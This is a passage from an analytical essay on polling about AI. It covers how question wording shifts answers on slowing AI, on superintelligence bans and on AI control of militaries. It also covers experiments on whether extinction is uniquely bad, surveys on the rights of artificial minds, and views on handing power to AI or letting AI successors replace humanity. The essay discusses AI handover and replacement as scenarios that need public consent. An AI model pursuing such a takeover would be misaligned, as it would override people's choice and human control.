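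The order of the questions could have affected the answers too. Teslo discusses employment first, and if respondents were also asked about it first, the thought of losing their jobs may have made them gloomier about being ruled by AI. A pollster could test this by reversing the order for half the sample.

### How much the wording matters

Two polls from September 2026 show how much wording can change people's answers. Both are among the five national surveys compared in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). When CBS News and YouGov asked what American companies should do about the speed of AI research, 55 per cent of respondents said the companies should slow down or stop. About a week later, 77 per cent chose one of those answers in a Quinnipiac University poll, which specified that the companies would slow down or stop only until someone could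 evaluate the safety of their systems. That condition makes both options sound temporary and sensible. The share who wanted companies to stop was 12 per cent in the CBS News and YouGov poll and 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll. News between the two polls may have changed some minds, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

Opposition to superintelligence varies in the same way. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* mentions an earlier poll in which 30 per cent of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed, compared with the 45 per cent in the Blue Rose poll who want no superintelligent agents to exist. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building it. Someone who wants to wait until it is safe could oppose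 building it now without wanting a permanent ban.

A more favourable description can produce very different answers. In a 2025 survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, 35 per cent supported letting an AI control all of the world's largest militaries, with the stated goal of reducing war casualties, and 56 per cent opposed it. *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025) takes its headline figure from the same survey. These voters were younger than the Blue Rose sample, so wording may not explain the whole difference. But support from a third of young voters for such an extreme proposal suggests that opinion is less settled than Teslo's word "emphatically" implies.

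Opinions are also easier to change when people haven't thought much about a subject. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that Americans ranked AI only 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. 39 per cent were pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on society, 18 per cent were optimistic and 29 per cent weren't sure.

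### Why people say no

People might reject rule by AI because they think it would rule badly. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), only 20 per cent of Americans agreed that generative AI can tell right from wrong, and 22 per cent agreed that it makes the right decisions without human supervision. Alexander wants to hand over power only to an AI that people have found to be fully aligned. Someone who thinks such an AI is impossible may reject a world run by AI without considering whether they would accept a perfect ruler.

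Other people may object to losing control however well the AI governs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. According to a comment in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, people are fairly comfortable with giving AI a role, "just not letting it make the final call." But people would give the same answers whether they want control for its own sake or only distrust AI. To separate the two groups, a pollster could tell half the sample to assume that the AI is certain to be benevolent, and measure how much less that half objects than the other.

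Asking people to choose between futures would also help. Like the developer in Teslo's earlier essay, some of the 59 per cent who reject a world run by superintelligent AI might accept it if they thought the alternative was something worse, such as nuclear war.

### How bad would extinction be?

Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. He expected most people to disagree.

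Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups of participants read altered versions.

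| What participants read | British who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes alone | 23% | 19% |
| The same outcomes for zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| If humanity survives, the future will be very long and better than today in every way | 77% | 67% |

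The percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in some other order. If we include them, the British figures in the first and last rows are 19 and 67 per cent, so describing a wonderful future still has a very large effect.

Schubert and colleagues think people normally concentrate on the victims. A catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of us causes most of the deaths that extinction would. People notice the loss of the future more when the victims are zebras, or when humans become sterile and nobody dies. The sterility case is the closest of these to Scheffler's infertile world and to Shiller's plan for a gradual decline, though Shiller's last generations would choose it. Even in the sterility case, fewer than half of respondents found extinction uniquely bad, and the increase among Americans could be due to chance.

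Besides changing the quality of the future, the last version told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the reminder about long-term consequences didn't mention. Some people may have been reacting to that loss. None of the versions included successors to humanity, either. The artificial successors Shiller describes could keep our libraries and enjoy our music, so the experiments don't show how many people would mind extinction if such successors existed.

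The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. People who prioritise existential risk therefore tend to start from a view that most of the public doesn't share, at least at first. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the experiments, Schubert (2019) suggests that ordinary people's opinions on extinction may be unstable because few have thought about it.

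A minority of people don't think human extinction would be bad. In three surveys reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in the United States and China said that extinction within a century would be bad, between 6.5 and 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. Those who called it good aren't necessarily successionists, since the question didn't mention successors and some may simply have a low opinion of humanity.

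Two of the strongest reasons participants gave for calling extinction bad were the loss of all human progress and our duty to protect future generations. Machines that carried on our science might preserve much of that progress, and Shiller would extend the duty to artificial generations. Neither reason clearly requires our heirs to be human, though many participants probably assumed they would be.

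The same paper gives another example of how wording affects answers. In one survey, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When a different group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

### Artificial minds

The Sentience Institute, an American research group, has run a survey called AIMS since 2021 to track what Americans think about artificial minds. It collected 3,500 responses in one wave in 2021 and two in 2023. By 2023, 71 per cent agreed that sentient AIs, meaning AIs with feelings, deserve respect, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. 69 per cent also supported a ban on creating sentient AI. These views are consistent, and Agar takes much the same position on post-persons.

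AIMS asked people to suppose that the AI could feel, which may explain why its respondents seem less hostile than the 72 per cent in the Blue Rose poll who oppose legal rights for AI. Someone who thinks today's chatbots are only tools could easily oppose rights for them but support rights for a machine that suffers.

In 2025 Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues published a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public about machines with subjective experience. The typical researcher gave a 25 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2034 and a 70 per cent chance by 2100. The public's estimates were similar, at 30 and 60 per cent. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such machines, but support was much weaker than for protecting animals or the environment. If these attitudes last, a large population of conscious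 machines might need protection from humans long before anyone proposed that they replace us.

### The people who build AI

There seems to be no proper survey of how many AI researchers favour replacement or handover. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show what they hope will happen afterwards. Plan A, for example, recommends both a slowdown and a handover in 2040.

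Teslo's figure of 30 to 40 per cent support for handover in the AI safety community is only a personal estimate. It is less reliable than a random sample of 40 people, which would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. "Some version of handover" could also mean anything from an AI that only prevents nuclear war to one that arranges the whole world. Williams calls the view mainstream in effective altruism, a movement with many members in AI safety, but he too is a critic of handover.

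Teslo thinks successionism is neither popular nor common, although she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better replaced them. An anonymous survey that described each arrangement separately would be cheap and would provide much better evidence than anyone's impressions.

### What opinion can settle

Public opinion matters most as evidence of whether people consent. If 59 per cent of American adults, more than 150 million people, reject a world run by superintelligent AI, a company that imposed such a world could hardly claim to act on their behalf. Even if it ruled them well, it would be doing so against their will. Teslo is right that people should have a say in such an important decision.

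A poll is a poor substitute for giving people a say. Respondents answer quickly, without hearing the arguments or bearing responsibility for the result. In the extinction experiments, a few sentences about the long term doubled the share of people who gave Parfit's answer. The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would give its members much longer to think, and they might reach conclusions quite different from the Blue Rose results.

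Americans also make up only about 4 per cent of humanity. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns against generalising from surveys in North America and Europe, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places several Southeast Asian countries among the world's most optimistic about AI. Being optimistic about AI products is different from wanting an AI government, but Indonesians may answer Blue Rose's questions differently from Americans.

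Even a well-informed global majority could be wrong about which future is better. In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup they approved of marriage between black and white people. Survey respondents are also judging posthuman lives, which nobody has yet lived. By Barnes's reasoning about disability, a posthuman's account of posthuman life would be better evidence than our guesses.

Surveys can't include posthumans yet, so Shiller could object that they leave out those with the most to gain from replacement. But as in Parfit's cases, the decision affects who will exist, so there is no fixed group of future beings to consult. If humanity continues, future humans will mostly be glad that it did, and if machines replace us, they may be just as glad. Waiting until the machines could answer wouldn't make the survey fair either, because their designers could choose their opinions and then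 make enough copies to outnumber everyone else.
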